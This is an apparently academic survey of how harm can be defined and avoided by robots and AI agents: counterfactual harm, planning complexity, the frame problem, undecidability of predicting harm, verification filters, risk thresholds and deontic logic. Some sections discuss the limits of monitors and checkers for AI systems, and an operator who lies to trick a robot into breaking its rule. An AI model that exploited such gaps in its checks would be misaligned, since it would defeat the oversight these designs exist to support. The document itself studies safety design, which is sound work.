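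The two accounts differ in the case of a driverless car that detects a stationary vehicle ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. Hitting the vehicle would have injured him more. Suppose the outcome is worth 1 if Bob is uninjured, 0.5 if the car hits the fence, and 0 if it hits the vehicle.

- Under Richens and colleagues' basic formula, with "don't intervene" as the default, the harm is max(0, 0 − 0.5) = 0.
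- Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, with a default utility of 1, the harm is 0.5. The car did not in fact hit the vehicle. With that fact fixed, not steering into the fence would have left Bob unhurt.

Beckers and colleagues add a third condition for what they call strict harm: the alternative would not actually have led to something worse. Steering into the fence fails this condition, so the manufacturer can argue that the car was right to do it. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved around the vehicle. If that was possible, alerting him is another alternative with a utility of 1, and the car did strictly harm him. Under this definition, Bob and the manufacturer disagree about whether he is a good enough driver to have done that, which the definition can't settle.

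### The two treatments again

Beckers and colleagues reworked the example of the two treatments with being cured as the default, and compared each option with the others. Treatment 1 now causes harm whenever a patient dies who would have survived with Treatment 2, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Treatment 2 causes every death that follows it, because the allergic reaction kills the patient before the disease can, so its harm is 0.2. Half of untreated patients die, and 92% of those would have survived with at least one of the treatments, so the harm of leaving patients untreated is 0.46.

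| Option | Survival | Harm compared with no treatment (Richens and colleagues) | Harm compared with all options (Beckers and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0.46 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.20 |

Beckers and colleagues see assigning zero harm to no treatment as a serious fault, because a hospital that wanted to minimize harm could treat nobody. Richens and colleagues' agent would still treat patients unless it was very averse to harm. If only Treatment 2 is available, treating scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and not treating scores 0.5, so the agent treats the patient as long as its harm aversion, λ, is below 3. But a strict rule against causing any expected harm would forbid Treatment 2 and let half the patients die.

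Richens and colleagues object in turn to the figure of 0.16. Nobody is worse off with Treatment 1 than with no treatment, so in ordinary medical language it is less effective for some patients, not harmful to them. A rule for robots that used the larger figure would make a robot answerable for every better option it didn't take.

### What nobody can observe

A trial can show that 20% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients die, but not which of the treated patients would have lived without treatment, because the same patient can't be both treated and untreated. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes how to calculate the range of harm rates that fit such data. For both Treatment 1 and Treatment 2, the proportion of patients harmed could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The figures of 0 and 0.1 come from assumptions about who is robust, resistant or allergic. If those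 assumptions are wrong, an agent could prefer the more harmful treatment.

Sawant and Stensrud's main objection is that comparing treatments two at a time can lead in a circle. They invented three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis:

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die; 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics; 1/2 recover with side effects |
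| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics; 1/6 recover without side effects |

They rank the results from worst to best as death, resistance to strong antibiotics, resistance to weak antibiotics, latent tuberculosis, recovery with side effects, and recovery without side effects. An option harms a patient if her result is worse than it would have been under the current standard treatment.

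Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics harm between a third and a half of patients and benefit the rest. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. A doctor who switches treatments whenever at least as many patients benefit as are harmed will therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm between two thirds and five sixths of patients.

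This version of the definition counts how many people are worse off but ignores by how much, so a slightly milder recovery matters as much as a life saved. The circle also depends on changing the baseline after each comparison. With one fixed default, Richens and colleagues' rule gives every action a single score, so it can't produce a circle. In medicine, though, the baseline changes, because the treatment that wins one trial can become the standard treatment in the next.

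Sawant and Stensrud would define a treatment as harmful if its average utility is lower than the standard treatment's. A trial can measure this, and the resulting ranking is always consistent once someone has assigned a utility to each result. But the ranking depends heavily on the utilities chosen. If the six results are worth 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5. With other values that keep the results in the same order, strong antibiotics can come out best or worst. This definition also can't distinguish Treatment 1 from Treatment 2, and the reason for comparing individual patients' outcomes was to tell those two apart.

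Researchers have continued to extend the counterfactual approach. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to programs that make a series of decisions with more than two options. It compares two actions and defines the harm rate as the proportion of people for whom the action that is better on average turns out worse. This definition needs no default action, but it still depends on knowing how both actions would have affected the same person. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm using a baseline decision and the AI's internal model of causes. A mistake in that model could make a harmful decision look harmless to the AI.

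### What each definition needs

The definitions also differ in how much computation they take. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action caused harm is intractable in general under their definition, because a program may have to try a huge number of combinations of facts to hold fixed. They expect that most real cases involve too few variables for this to matter. Richens and colleagues doubt this, and point out that even their own aripiprazole model allows infinitely many doses.

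Most of the work, however, lies in supplying the information that each definition takes for granted:

| Definition of harm | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|
| A listed condition | the list, and a test for each condition |
| An unrequested change | a fluent for everything that could matter, and weights if some changes are worse than others |
| A goal that someone can no longer reach | other agents' possible goals and the actions open to them |
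| A worse result than the default action would have given | a causal model, the person's utilities, a default action and sometimes a choice of causal paths |
| A result below the default utility, when an alternative would have been better | a causal model, the person's utilities, a default utility and a list of alternatives |
| A lower average utility than the standard action | the average results of each action, and the person's utilities |

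## Predicting what an action will cause

A definition of harm is useful to a robot only if the robot can predict what its actions will cause. The amount of computation this takes varies enormously between rules. Some rules require the robot to simulate one plan it already has. Others require it to find a plan that causes no harm, or to show that no other plan would have been less harmful.

Suppose a planner describes the world with 100 fluents, each either true or false. There are then 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30. A computer that examined a billion states every second would need about 40 trillion years to examine them all. Simulating a plan of 50 actions involves only 51 states, because a program begins with the starting state and applies each action to the state before it. But a search for a harmless plan may have to examine a large part of the 10^30 states.

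| Job | Example | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate a given plan | Does archiving paper.tex and then deleting it lose the paper? | grows in proportion to the length of the plan |
| Find a harmless plan | Is there any way to free disk space without losing a file? | grows exponentially with the number of fluents, for every known method |
| Compare a plan with every alternative | Would some other plan have saved the file that this one lost? | the same |

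### What an action leaves unchanged

A simulation has to carry over every fact an action doesn't change. In ordinary logic, the statement "archiving puts a copy on tape" implies nothing about whether the disk is still too full afterwards. The designer has to add that archiving doesn't affect disk use. With 20 actions, 100 fluents (facts that can change over time) and three changes per action, this takes 20 × 97 = 1,940 extra statements. The frame problem is how to express what stays the same in a practical way.

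Planning languages solve the frame problem with the STRIPS convention that a fact stays as it was unless an action's effects mention it. But leaving an effect out of an action's description then amounts to predicting that it won't happen.

In an example from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), a robot has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model includes everything that affects how long this takes, but its designers overlooked the fact that pushing the box over a rug dirties the rug. The robot takes the direct route and dirties the rug. A rule against dirtying rugs wouldn't have prevented this, because the robot's model would still have predicted that the rug would stay clean.

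Saisubramanian and colleagues think such gaps are inevitable, since designers can't foresee every place where a robot will work. They propose two remedies. In one, the robot learns a penalty for side effects by exploring or from feedback, such as a person approving or correcting its actions. In the other, a person makes small changes to the surroundings, which here could mean covering the rug. They intend both for side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. A robot that learns by exploring may have to dirty the rug before it learns to avoid doing so, which would be unacceptable if the side effect were an injury.

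### Indirect effects

Many of an action's effects follow from other effects. If a robot moves a table, it also moves the vase on top. Working out these indirect effects is called the ramification problem. A designer can write general rules and let the program derive the indirect effects instead of listing them under every action, but the rules may not determine what happens.

Rules about what is always true may not determine what an action will cause, as Bylander (1994) describes in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*. Suppose at least one of A, B and C is always true, and an action makes A false when B and C are already false. Then B or C must become true, but the rule doesn't determine which. For example, suppose a package is always on the truck, on the pavement or in the road. If a robot tips it off the truck, the rule doesn't determine whether it lands on the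 pavement or in the road, where it could cause an accident.

Bylander removes the ambiguity by having the designer rank the possible facts, so that each action has exactly one result. If "not in the road" ranks above "not on the pavement", the simulation always puts the package on the pavement, even when it would really land in the road.

A robot can also break a rule that it obeys in its model, if the model omits a harm that an action causes. Briggs's *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* describes a robot in a room full of towers made of soda cans. Its only moral rule is not to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. The operator doesn't own the red tower, so the robot refuses an order to knock it down. The operator then turns the robot to face the red tower and tells it to go straight. In the robot's model, going straight changes only the robot's position,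 so it drives into the tower.

The designer can add a rule that going straight destroys a tower directly in front. But the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple into it. If the robot can also throw things and repaint towers, the number of such rules grows quickly.

Adding all of them would create another problem, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated with a series of robots. The first fails because it misses an obvious consequence of its action. The second works through so many irrelevant consequences that it never acts, and the third also fails to act because it is busy listing the consequences it has decided to ignore. Dennett also called this the frame problem, using the term more broadly than logicians do. Briggs describes a robotic weapon that, during an enemy attack, computes millions of ways its operators might be misusing it.

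The simulation can also start from the wrong state. The operator might say that the robot's sensor is broken and the red tower is really green. If the robot trusts its sensor over the operator, the operator can claim that the owner has just given him the tower. A robot that stops believing anyone who gives a forbidden order is harder to trick, but it can't help an honest person who mixed up two towers. Briggs suggests that the robot state its prediction, "if I go straight, I will knock down the red tower", and see whether the operator still wants to go ahead. This exposes honest mistakes, but it doesn't stop an operator from lying again.

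### Finding a plan

Bylander proved that determining whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the program takes.

A simple method shows why planning needs little memory. To find out whether a plan of at most N actions leads from state S to state G, the program tries every possible state M as the midpoint. For each one, it checks whether N/2 actions can lead from S to M and another N/2 from M to G, splitting each half in the same way. With 100 fluents, the shortest plan has fewer than 2^100 actions because it never visits the same state twice. About 100 halvings therefore reduce the problem to single actions. The program stores only about 100 midpoints of 100 bits each, which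 is little more than a kilobyte, but it may have to try 10^30 midpoints at each level.

Forbidding certain states leaves the problem in this class, because the program can check each state as it goes. It doesn't make the problem easier either, since ordinary planning is the special case where nothing is forbidden.

Planning is PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (2026) shows that this also holds with two preconditions and one effect, which disproves one of Bylander's conjectures. The paper leaves open exactly how hard planning is when every action has one precondition and one effect.

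Whether actions can undo each other matters more. If they can only make fluents true, a plan never needs more actions than there are fluents, and the problem drops to NP-complete, which means a program can check a proposed plan quickly even if finding one is hard. Weld and Etzioni relied on reversible actions to make tidying up easy, but reversible actions also allow the shortest plan to become exponentially long.

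Bylander found a few cases that a program can always solve quickly, including the one where actions have no preconditions. That changes if the designer adds general rules for indirect effects, of the form "if these facts are true, so is this one". Planning is then PSPACE-complete even when every action has no preconditions and one effect. Weld and Etzioni's ban on such rules therefore had an advantage.

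All these results assume a fixed list of objects. David Chapman had shown that planning is undecidable in a richer language where actions can in effect create new objects, meaning that no program can determine in every case whether a plan exists. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, worked out when this happens. According to Bylander's summary, they found that planning of Chapman's kind is undecidable only if the number of objects is infinite. An agent that could create any number of files might face this problem, but one limited to a million files would not.

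Planners nevertheless work well on many practical problems. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) reports Bylander's explanation that people exploit the structure of the particular problem they care about. The worst-case result means that nobody can promise a warehouse robot will plan quickly in every warehouse, though it may still do so in a given one. Safety guarantees usually need that kind of promise.

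### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

To apply the do-no-harm principle of Lindner and colleagues, a program has to run more than one simulation, because it must check that each harm in the final state would still be there whichever actions the agent skipped. If skipping one action makes a later one impossible, the simulation skips the later one too. Events outside the agent's control still happen on schedule. In the trolley problem, for example, the tram moves at moments 1 and 2 whether or not anyone has pulled the lever.

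Skipping one action at a time is not enough, because some harms disappear only if the agent skips several actions together. Suppose a plan deletes paper.tex and then wipes the whole disk, and there is no copy on tape. If the agent skips only one of these actions, the other still destroys the paper.

A program may therefore have to test every subset of the plan's actions. A plan of 30 actions has about a billion subsets, which take 18 minutes to test at a million simulations per second. A plan of 60 actions would take over 36,000 years.

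The test is stricter than a dont-disturb constraint in one respect. Suppose a patient is in pain, and a robot gives her a painkiller and then a drug that cancels it. The constraint "don't make a pain-free patient hurt" doesn't rule out this plan, because she was in pain at the start. The plan does fail under the do-no-harm principle, because she would have been free of pain without the second drug. The test is more lenient in another respect, because it checks only the final state. A harm that the plan later repairs doesn't count unless the designer adds a fluent that records it permanently.

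Lindner and colleagues proved how hard it is to check a finished plan against each of six principles:

| Principle | A plan passes if | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | no action in it is bad in itself | time proportional to the plan's length |
| Do no harm | skipping actions would not have prevented any of its harms | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | none of its harms is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
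| Double effect | it meets five conditions, including the previous one | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | no other plan would have avoided any of its harms | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarian | no other reachable final state is better | PSPACE-complete |

For a co-NP problem, a "no" answer is easy to confirm. To show that a plan fails the do-no-harm test, it is enough to name one harm and one set of actions to skip, then run a single simulation to confirm the failure. Showing that a plan passes requires ruling out every such set.

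The Asimovian principle is harder to test because its "or, through inaction" clause requires a search for alternative plans, which may contain actions that the original didn't and may be exponentially long. Lindner and colleagues prove the difficulty by taking any planning problem whose goal is a single fact and calling the absence of that fact a harm. If the fact is false at the start, doing nothing is impermissible exactly when some plan would make it true. A program that could apply the Asimovian test could therefore solve any such planning problem, so the test is at least as hard as planning.

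The deontological test takes little computation because people predict what actions will cause beforehand, when they decide which ones are bad. A robot that follows a list of forbidden actions doesn't need to forecast their effects, but the list doesn't protect against harms that permitted actions cause in combination.

Besides checking plans, a robot has to produce one that passes. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a student project supervised by Lindner and Mattmüller, describes and evaluates several ways to generate plans that satisfy the do-no-harm principle.

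Comparing plans would take computation even if forecasts were perfect. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, imagines an oracle that instantly gives the moral value of any plan's outcome. An agent that wants the best plan still has to ask the oracle about each one. With four available actions, each usable at most once, there are 15 combinations, or 64 plans if the order matters. With ten actions, there are 1,023 combinations and 9,864,100 ordered plans.

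From this and many similar results, Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, where a perfect machine must find the best answer in every case. He accepts that an intractable problem is harmless if it always stays small. A rule against harm requires only an acceptable plan, but Stenseke replies that somebody still has to justify how far an acceptable plan may fall short of the best one.

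### Predicting what a program will do

Some predictions are impossible in general, however much time a computer has. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

To prove this, suppose a program H always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program D that takes another program's code and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own code. If H answers that the program stops, D runs forever; otherwise, D stops. When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of whatever H answers about it, so H is wrong.

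Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this to show that no program can always predict harm. Their proof is a reduction, which means that it shows how a solution to one problem would also solve another:

1. Suppose a checker could determine, for any program and any input, whether running the program will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and input I. Build a new program that runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anybody, and then does something that harms humans.
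3. The new program reaches the harmful step only if T stops. It therefore harms humans exactly when T stops on I.
4. The checker's answer about the new program thus reveals whether T stops. Since no program can determine that in every case, the checker can't exist.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, had already built a moral dilemma on the same theorem. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software to control a railway switch. She may have hidden something in it that will one day send a train onto a track where people are working. A robot has the full source code and must keep her in custody if the software is malicious and release her if it isn't. The code determines which choice is right, but no program can find the right choice in every case.

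The robot's task remains impossible even if the switch software always responds quickly, which might seem to avoid the halting problem. Englert and colleagues have the engineer promise that her program always finishes within a time proportional to the length of its input. For any program B and input y, she can still write software that, when it receives a signal n characters long, simulates the first n steps of B on y. If B stops within those steps, the software misdirects the train. Otherwise it does nothing. This software always finishes quickly, and some signal causes a crash exactly when B eventually stops. The difficulty now comes from having to consider every possible signal.

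### Building only what can be checked

These proofs show that no single method works for every program, but they don't rule out proving many particular programs safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) make this their main reply in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. A designer can start with components that have a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

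They give neural networks as an example. An ordinary network performs a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always stops. If its input is L bits long, a program could in principle check all 2^L inputs. This makes the problem decidable but not necessarily practical to solve, because an input of just 100 bits again gives about 10^30 cases.

Melo and colleagues' more practical proposal is a filter in which a second program, the judge, examines each output, and the system replaces any rejected output with one the judge accepts. This fails if the system never produces an output, as can happen when an agent runs a network in a loop. They therefore want every system to reach a final state within a fixed number of steps. They acknowledge that stopping makes a system's safety decidable but doesn't make the system safe.

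The judge is the weak point for a rule against harm. A program can easily judge whether a number lies between 0 and 1, for example, but to judge whether "go straight" is harmful, it needs information about the red tower. The filter works perfectly for any property of the output itself, but the judge needs a model of the world to predict injuries.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They agree that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but doubt that it extends to a superintelligence, meaning a system far more intelligent than any human. Such a system would have the state of the world as its input, and they argue that restricting it enough to verify it would make it useless for problems such as epidemics and poverty. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes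 the related argument that, for a system able to run any program, no verifier can certify safe behaviour on all inputs. A program can check a structural property, such as whether a machine has at most 100 states, but safety depends on behaviour. The paper adds that some systems will be safe even though their safety can't be proved in the logic their designers use.

A designer can respond by refusing to run anything that comes without a proof, since checking a proof is routine even though finding one may be impossible. Englert and colleagues recommend this approach, asking the makers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check.

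Alfonseca and colleagues say that any practical method of deciding whether a machine is harmful will have an error rate above zero. But the errors can all be of one kind. A checker that approves only programs it has proven harmless never approves a harmful one, as long as its model of harm is right, though it also rejects some harmless ones. In the railway case, a robot with this policy never releases a malicious engineer but may hold an innocent one forever.

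The main obstacles for the planners that began this line of work are computing time and the accuracy of the model, not undecidability. With a fixed number of fluents, a program could eventually answer all the questions about plans.

### Acting on incomplete information

In another of Englert and colleagues' dilemmas, a bystander sees a villain pulling a lever to send a trolley towards some workers, and can stop her only by shooting her. The switch has rusted solid, so the workers are in no danger and the shot would injure her for nothing, but the bystander doesn't know this. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the computation is already easy and the inputs don't include the state of the switch.

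Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues (2006), in *Asimovian Multiagents*, dropped classical planning's assumption that the agent knows everything about the starting state. They wanted to give behavioural guarantees for teams of people and software agents, after seeing such teams fail or perform worse in unexpected ways. They based these guarantees on Asimov's first two laws and found three obstacles. Asimov wrote the laws for one robot and one human, but their agents worked in teams. "Harm" needed a concrete meaning in each application. Finally, neither the agents nor the people had perfect information.

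The last of these affects obedience as well as harm. Suppose a fire commander sends a crew up a staircase, and a robot inside the building has a blurred image that might show the stairs have collapsed. The First Law requires the robot to object if they have, but if they haven't, the Second Law requires it to obey, and people may die because of the delay if it objects. The commander may also know something the robot doesn't. Schurr and colleagues argue that an agent must detect and overcome such uncertainty while still following the laws. They tried different ways of doing this in two applications.

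One way to overcome uncertainty is to gather more information before acting. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent is 95% sure that a copy of paper.tex is on tape. If it deletes the file now, there is a 5% chance that the paper is lost. It can first consult the tape's index, which gives the right answer 99% of the time. If the index lists the copy, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that there is none:

(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0005

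The risk has fallen from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 1,900.

This calculation is easy because it involves only one uncertain fact. Stenseke describes a version of the trolley problem with eight connected variables, including whether it is raining, whether the train operators are stressed and whether someone pulls the lever. In a network like this, each variable's probability depends on the variables that influence it. Calculating an exact probability in such networks is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating one.

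The calculation is fast in some networks, such as chains, where each variable depends only on the one before it. A fast approximation also exists for networks in which no probability is close to zero. This condition is a problem for a harm-avoidance rule, because accidents often depend on rare events such as brakes failing.

Deciding when to gather information and when to act is harder still. The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which an agent receives only clues about the current state and must track how likely each state is. An optimal policy accounts for the value of information, so the agent consults the tape index exactly when doing so is worth the time. Stenseke reports that finding such a policy is PSPACE-complete for a limited number of steps and undecidable if there is no limit.

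### From "never" to a threshold

When an agent can't be certain of the outcome, "never cause harm" doesn't determine what it may do. A designer can replace it with a limit on risk:

P(harm | action, what the agent knows) ≤ τ

The agent may take an action only if the probability of harm, given everything it knows, is at most the threshold τ. If τ is 1%, the agent may not delete paper.tex while the risk is 5%, but may delete it once the index shows that the copy exists.

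The stit logic's duty to refrain forbids only guaranteed harm. At the opposite extreme, a threshold of zero forbids every action that could lead to harm, however unlikely. A robot following this rule could not drive a car, or give a patient a drug that kills one person in ten million. The disk-cleaning agent could not delete the paper even after consulting the index, because the index is sometimes wrong. Schmalz and Jain's worst-case calculation is equally strict, because it counts archiving the only copy as unsafe whether the tape drive destroys files half the time or once in a million times.

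If the rule also covers inaction, a threshold of zero may forbid everything. Suppose a robot finds an unconscious man in a burning building. Carrying him out has a 2% chance of injuring him, and leaving him there has a 60% chance. A threshold of zero rules out both options, while a threshold of 5% allows the rescue. But if carrying him out had a 10% chance of injuring him, the 5% threshold would also rule out both. The robot would need a further rule, such as "take the least risky option", and would again have to compare all its alternatives.

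The designer also has to decide whether the threshold applies to each action or to the whole plan. If it applies to each action, a plan of 20 actions can pass with a 0.9% risk at every step, although the chance that at least one causes harm is about 17% if the risks are independent. A threshold for the whole plan prevents this but doesn't limit how many plans the robot carries out. At a risk of one in a million per plan, a fleet of robots that completes a million plans has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

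A single threshold also applies equally to a bruise and a death. The designer can set a separate limit for each kind of harm, or limit the expected amount of harm, as Tait does in his version of the First Law. Either way, the designer has to choose a number, which Asimov's wording did not require.

For minor harms, Saisubramanian and colleagues reverse the priorities. Their robot first works out how well it could do its task if it ignored side effects. It then reduces side effects as far as it can without losing more than a set amount of performance, called the slack. If the fastest route takes 100 seconds and the slack is 10 seconds, the robot will go around the rug only if that route takes no more than 110 seconds. Because the rule limits the performance lost but not the harm done, it may be acceptable for a rug but would be a poor rule for injuries.

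Any threshold applies to the probability that the agent calculates, which may be wrong. The box-pushing robot's model has no fluent for dirt on the rug, so the robot calculates the risk of dirtying the rug as zero. Even a threshold of zero would let the robot push the box straight across.

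## Handling obligations that conflict or have been broken

Dont-disturb constraints never conflict, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. Obligations, however, can easily conflict. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone promises Jones that she will meet him now and promises Smith that she will not meet Jones now. People do make such promises under pressure, and then seem to have two duties they can't both fulfill.

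### How one conflict spreads

Let j stand for "she meets Jones". SDL turns the two promises into a contradiction in four lines:

| Line | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O j | the promise to Jones |
| 2 | O¬j | the promise to Smith |
| 3 | O j → ¬O¬j | axiom A3, which rules out conflicting duties |
| 4 | ¬O¬j | lines 1 and 3 |

Line 4 contradicts line 2, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The hospital robots that Bringsjord and colleagues proposed may do only what they can prove permissible. If their code contained one such conflict, they could prove any action permissible, including ending a patient's life support.

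Removing A3 gets rid of the contradiction but not the problem. Let r be any statement at all. Logic alone guarantees that if j is true, then r is true if j is also false. SDL's other rules turn this into a statement about duties:

O j → (O¬j → O r)

When two conflicting promises both hold, O r ("r is obligatory") follows for any r. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call this deontic explosion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* adds that everything also becomes forbidden, since r can be the negation of any action.

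Most real conflicts are less direct. Suppose you have agreed to meet a friend for lunch at noon, but at noon your child starts choking and needs to go to hospital. Logic alone doesn't rule out doing both, so SDL produces a contradiction only if the designer adds a premise that nobody does both in any ideal world. Few people would find this choice difficult, because the duty to the child overrides the duty to meet your friend. SDL can't express this because it has no way to rank duties.

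### Chisholm's paradox

A code without conflicts can still fail once somebody breaks a rule. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963, and Bringsjord and colleagues retell his example with a surgeon called Jones. Let s mean "Jones performs lifesaving surgery" and t mean "Jones tells the patient that he will perform it".

| Line | Formula | Meaning or source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O s | Jones ought to operate |
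| 2 | O(s → t) | It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient he will |
| 3 | ¬s → O¬t | If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient he will |
| 4 | ¬s | He doesn't operate |
| 5 | O s → O t | line 2 and axiom A2 |
| 6 | O t | lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O¬t | lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬O¬t | line 6 and axiom A3 |

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, even though the first four lines describe a possible situation. Bringsjord and colleagues thought it had probably happened in some hospital.

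Line 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only once someone has broken another obligation. Lines 2 and 3 have different forms, so an obvious repair is to write them the same way. Neither version works:

- Line 3 could become O(¬s → ¬t). But this already follows from O s, and so does O(¬s → t). The rule then gives no guidance about what to tell the patient.
- Line 2 could become s → O t. In this logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the new line follows from the fact that Jones doesn't operate. The opposite rule, s → O¬t, follows too.

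Dropping A3 removes the contradiction, but Jones still has both a duty to tell the patient and a duty not to, so deontic explosion follows. Lines 1 and 7 also combine into O(s ∧ ¬t), a duty to operate without telling the patient. Logicians call this effect the pragmatic oddity, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it in the case of a broken promise, where the person ought to keep the promise and also apologise for not keeping it.

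A rule meant to limit harm can produce a duty to cause it. In James Forrester's 1984 puzzle, a man ought not to kill his mother, but if he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently. He does kill her, so he ought to kill her gently. Killing her gently implies killing her, and in SDL whatever a required act implies is also required, so he ought to kill her. A robot with the rules "do not injure anyone" and "if you injure someone, do it as lightly as possible" would have the same problem.

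Bringsjord and colleagues wanted their robots to take only permissible actions and to perform every obligatory one. The robots also need rules for what to do after a violation, because people in the hospital may not meet their own obligations. If Jones fails to operate, a robot that sends messages to patients has to know what to send. Much of what people would want from a careful robot, such as giving first aid after an assault, is a response to something that should not have happened.

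### Conditional obligation

One remedy is to make "if" part of the obligation itself. O(q / p) means that q ought to be so, given p. To interpret it, logicians rank the possible worlds from better to worse. O(q / p) is true if q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. For Jones, the ranking could be:

| Rank | Does he operate? | Does he tell the patient he will? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | yes | yes |
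| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes |

Jones operates in the best world, so he ought to operate. In the best world where he operates, he tells the patient that he will, so he ought to tell her if he operates. In the best world where he doesn't operate, he doesn't tell her that he will, so he ought not to tell her if he doesn't operate. These three duties are consistent with each other and with the further assumption that he doesn't operate.

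*Dyadic obligations* (2024) notes that this approach also handles rules with exceptions. Suppose Jones ought to operate but ought not to if he has a fever. The top-ranked worlds can be those where Jones is healthy and operates, while among the worlds where he has a fever, those where he stays at home rank highest.

The drawback is that the basic logic blocks an inference that a robot needs. A program can't conclude from "given that Jones doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient" and "Jones doesn't operate" that he ought not to tell her. If it could, Jones would have both this duty and the duty to tell her, which he has in the best world of all. The program can represent what would be best under each condition, but it can't derive what Jones ought to do now.

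José Carmo and Andrew Jones restore part of the inference by separating two kinds of duty. Ideal duties depend on what could have happened if people had decided differently, while actual duties also depend on what people have decided. Once the surgeon has decided not to operate, his ideal duty is to operate and tell the patient, and his actual duty is not to tell her. These duties can't contradict each other because the logic represents them with different operators.

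The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of which of the two should guide action. The surgeon can't follow both, and if neither guides action, the logic is of little practical use. A designer could tell a robot to follow its actual duties, but these depend partly on the robot's own decisions. If the robot decided not to help someone, it would be left with only the duties of a robot that doesn't help.

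The details of Carmo and Jones's logic have also been hard to get right. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) lists a 2017 paper by Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen on a conflict between some of its conditions, and a revision that Carmo and Jones published in 2022.

### Defaults and priorities

Another remedy treats duties as defeasible rules, which hold by default and give way to stronger ones. A review of John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the underlying method, which Raymond Reiter invented. A program starts with known facts and a list of default rules, then applies as many of the rules as it can without producing a contradiction. The resulting set of conclusions is called an extension.

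Horty adds priorities between defaults. In the lunch example, one default supports going to lunch and a stronger one supports going to the hospital. Both apply, but the stronger one defeats the weaker, so the only extension contains the trip to the hospital.

If neither default is stronger, there can be more than one extension. Suppose a robot can save either Ann or Ben but not both. One extension contains saving Ann and the other contains saving Ben. Horty develops two logics for such cases:

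- In one, the robot ought to do whatever appears in at least one extension. It ought to save Ann, and it ought to save Ben, but it has no duty to save both. The conflict stays visible without spreading, but the robot still needs some way to choose.
- In the other, the robot ought to do only what every extension supports. It ought to save Ann or Ben, and either choice fulfils this duty completely. But it has no duty to Ann in particular or to Ben in particular.

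Defaults also give a sensible answer about the surgeon. The rule that he should operate can't apply, because it contradicts the fact that he doesn't. The rule about telling the patient if he operates isn't triggered. Only the remaining rule applies, so he ought not to tell the patient that he will operate.

The logic no longer contains a duty to operate, so it has no record of what he did wrong. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) applies a similar method to a manager who ought to review a budget. It requires every duty to be consistent with the facts, so her duty to review the budget disappears once it is a fact that she has not done so. An investigator who used a program based on such a logic to check which duties a robot had broken would find none.

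Guido Governatori's defeasible deontic logic keeps the broken duty. He and Antonino Rotolo published a "logic of violations" in 2006, which he later cited in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014). It allows a rule to contain a chain of duties:

s ⊗ ¬t

This means Jones ought to operate and, if he doesn't, ought not to tell the patient he will. When he doesn't operate, the program derives that he has broken the first duty and that the second now applies. If two rules with opposite conclusions are equally strong, each blocks the other and neither duty follows. The woman who made two promises would then have neither a duty to meet Jones nor a duty to stay away.

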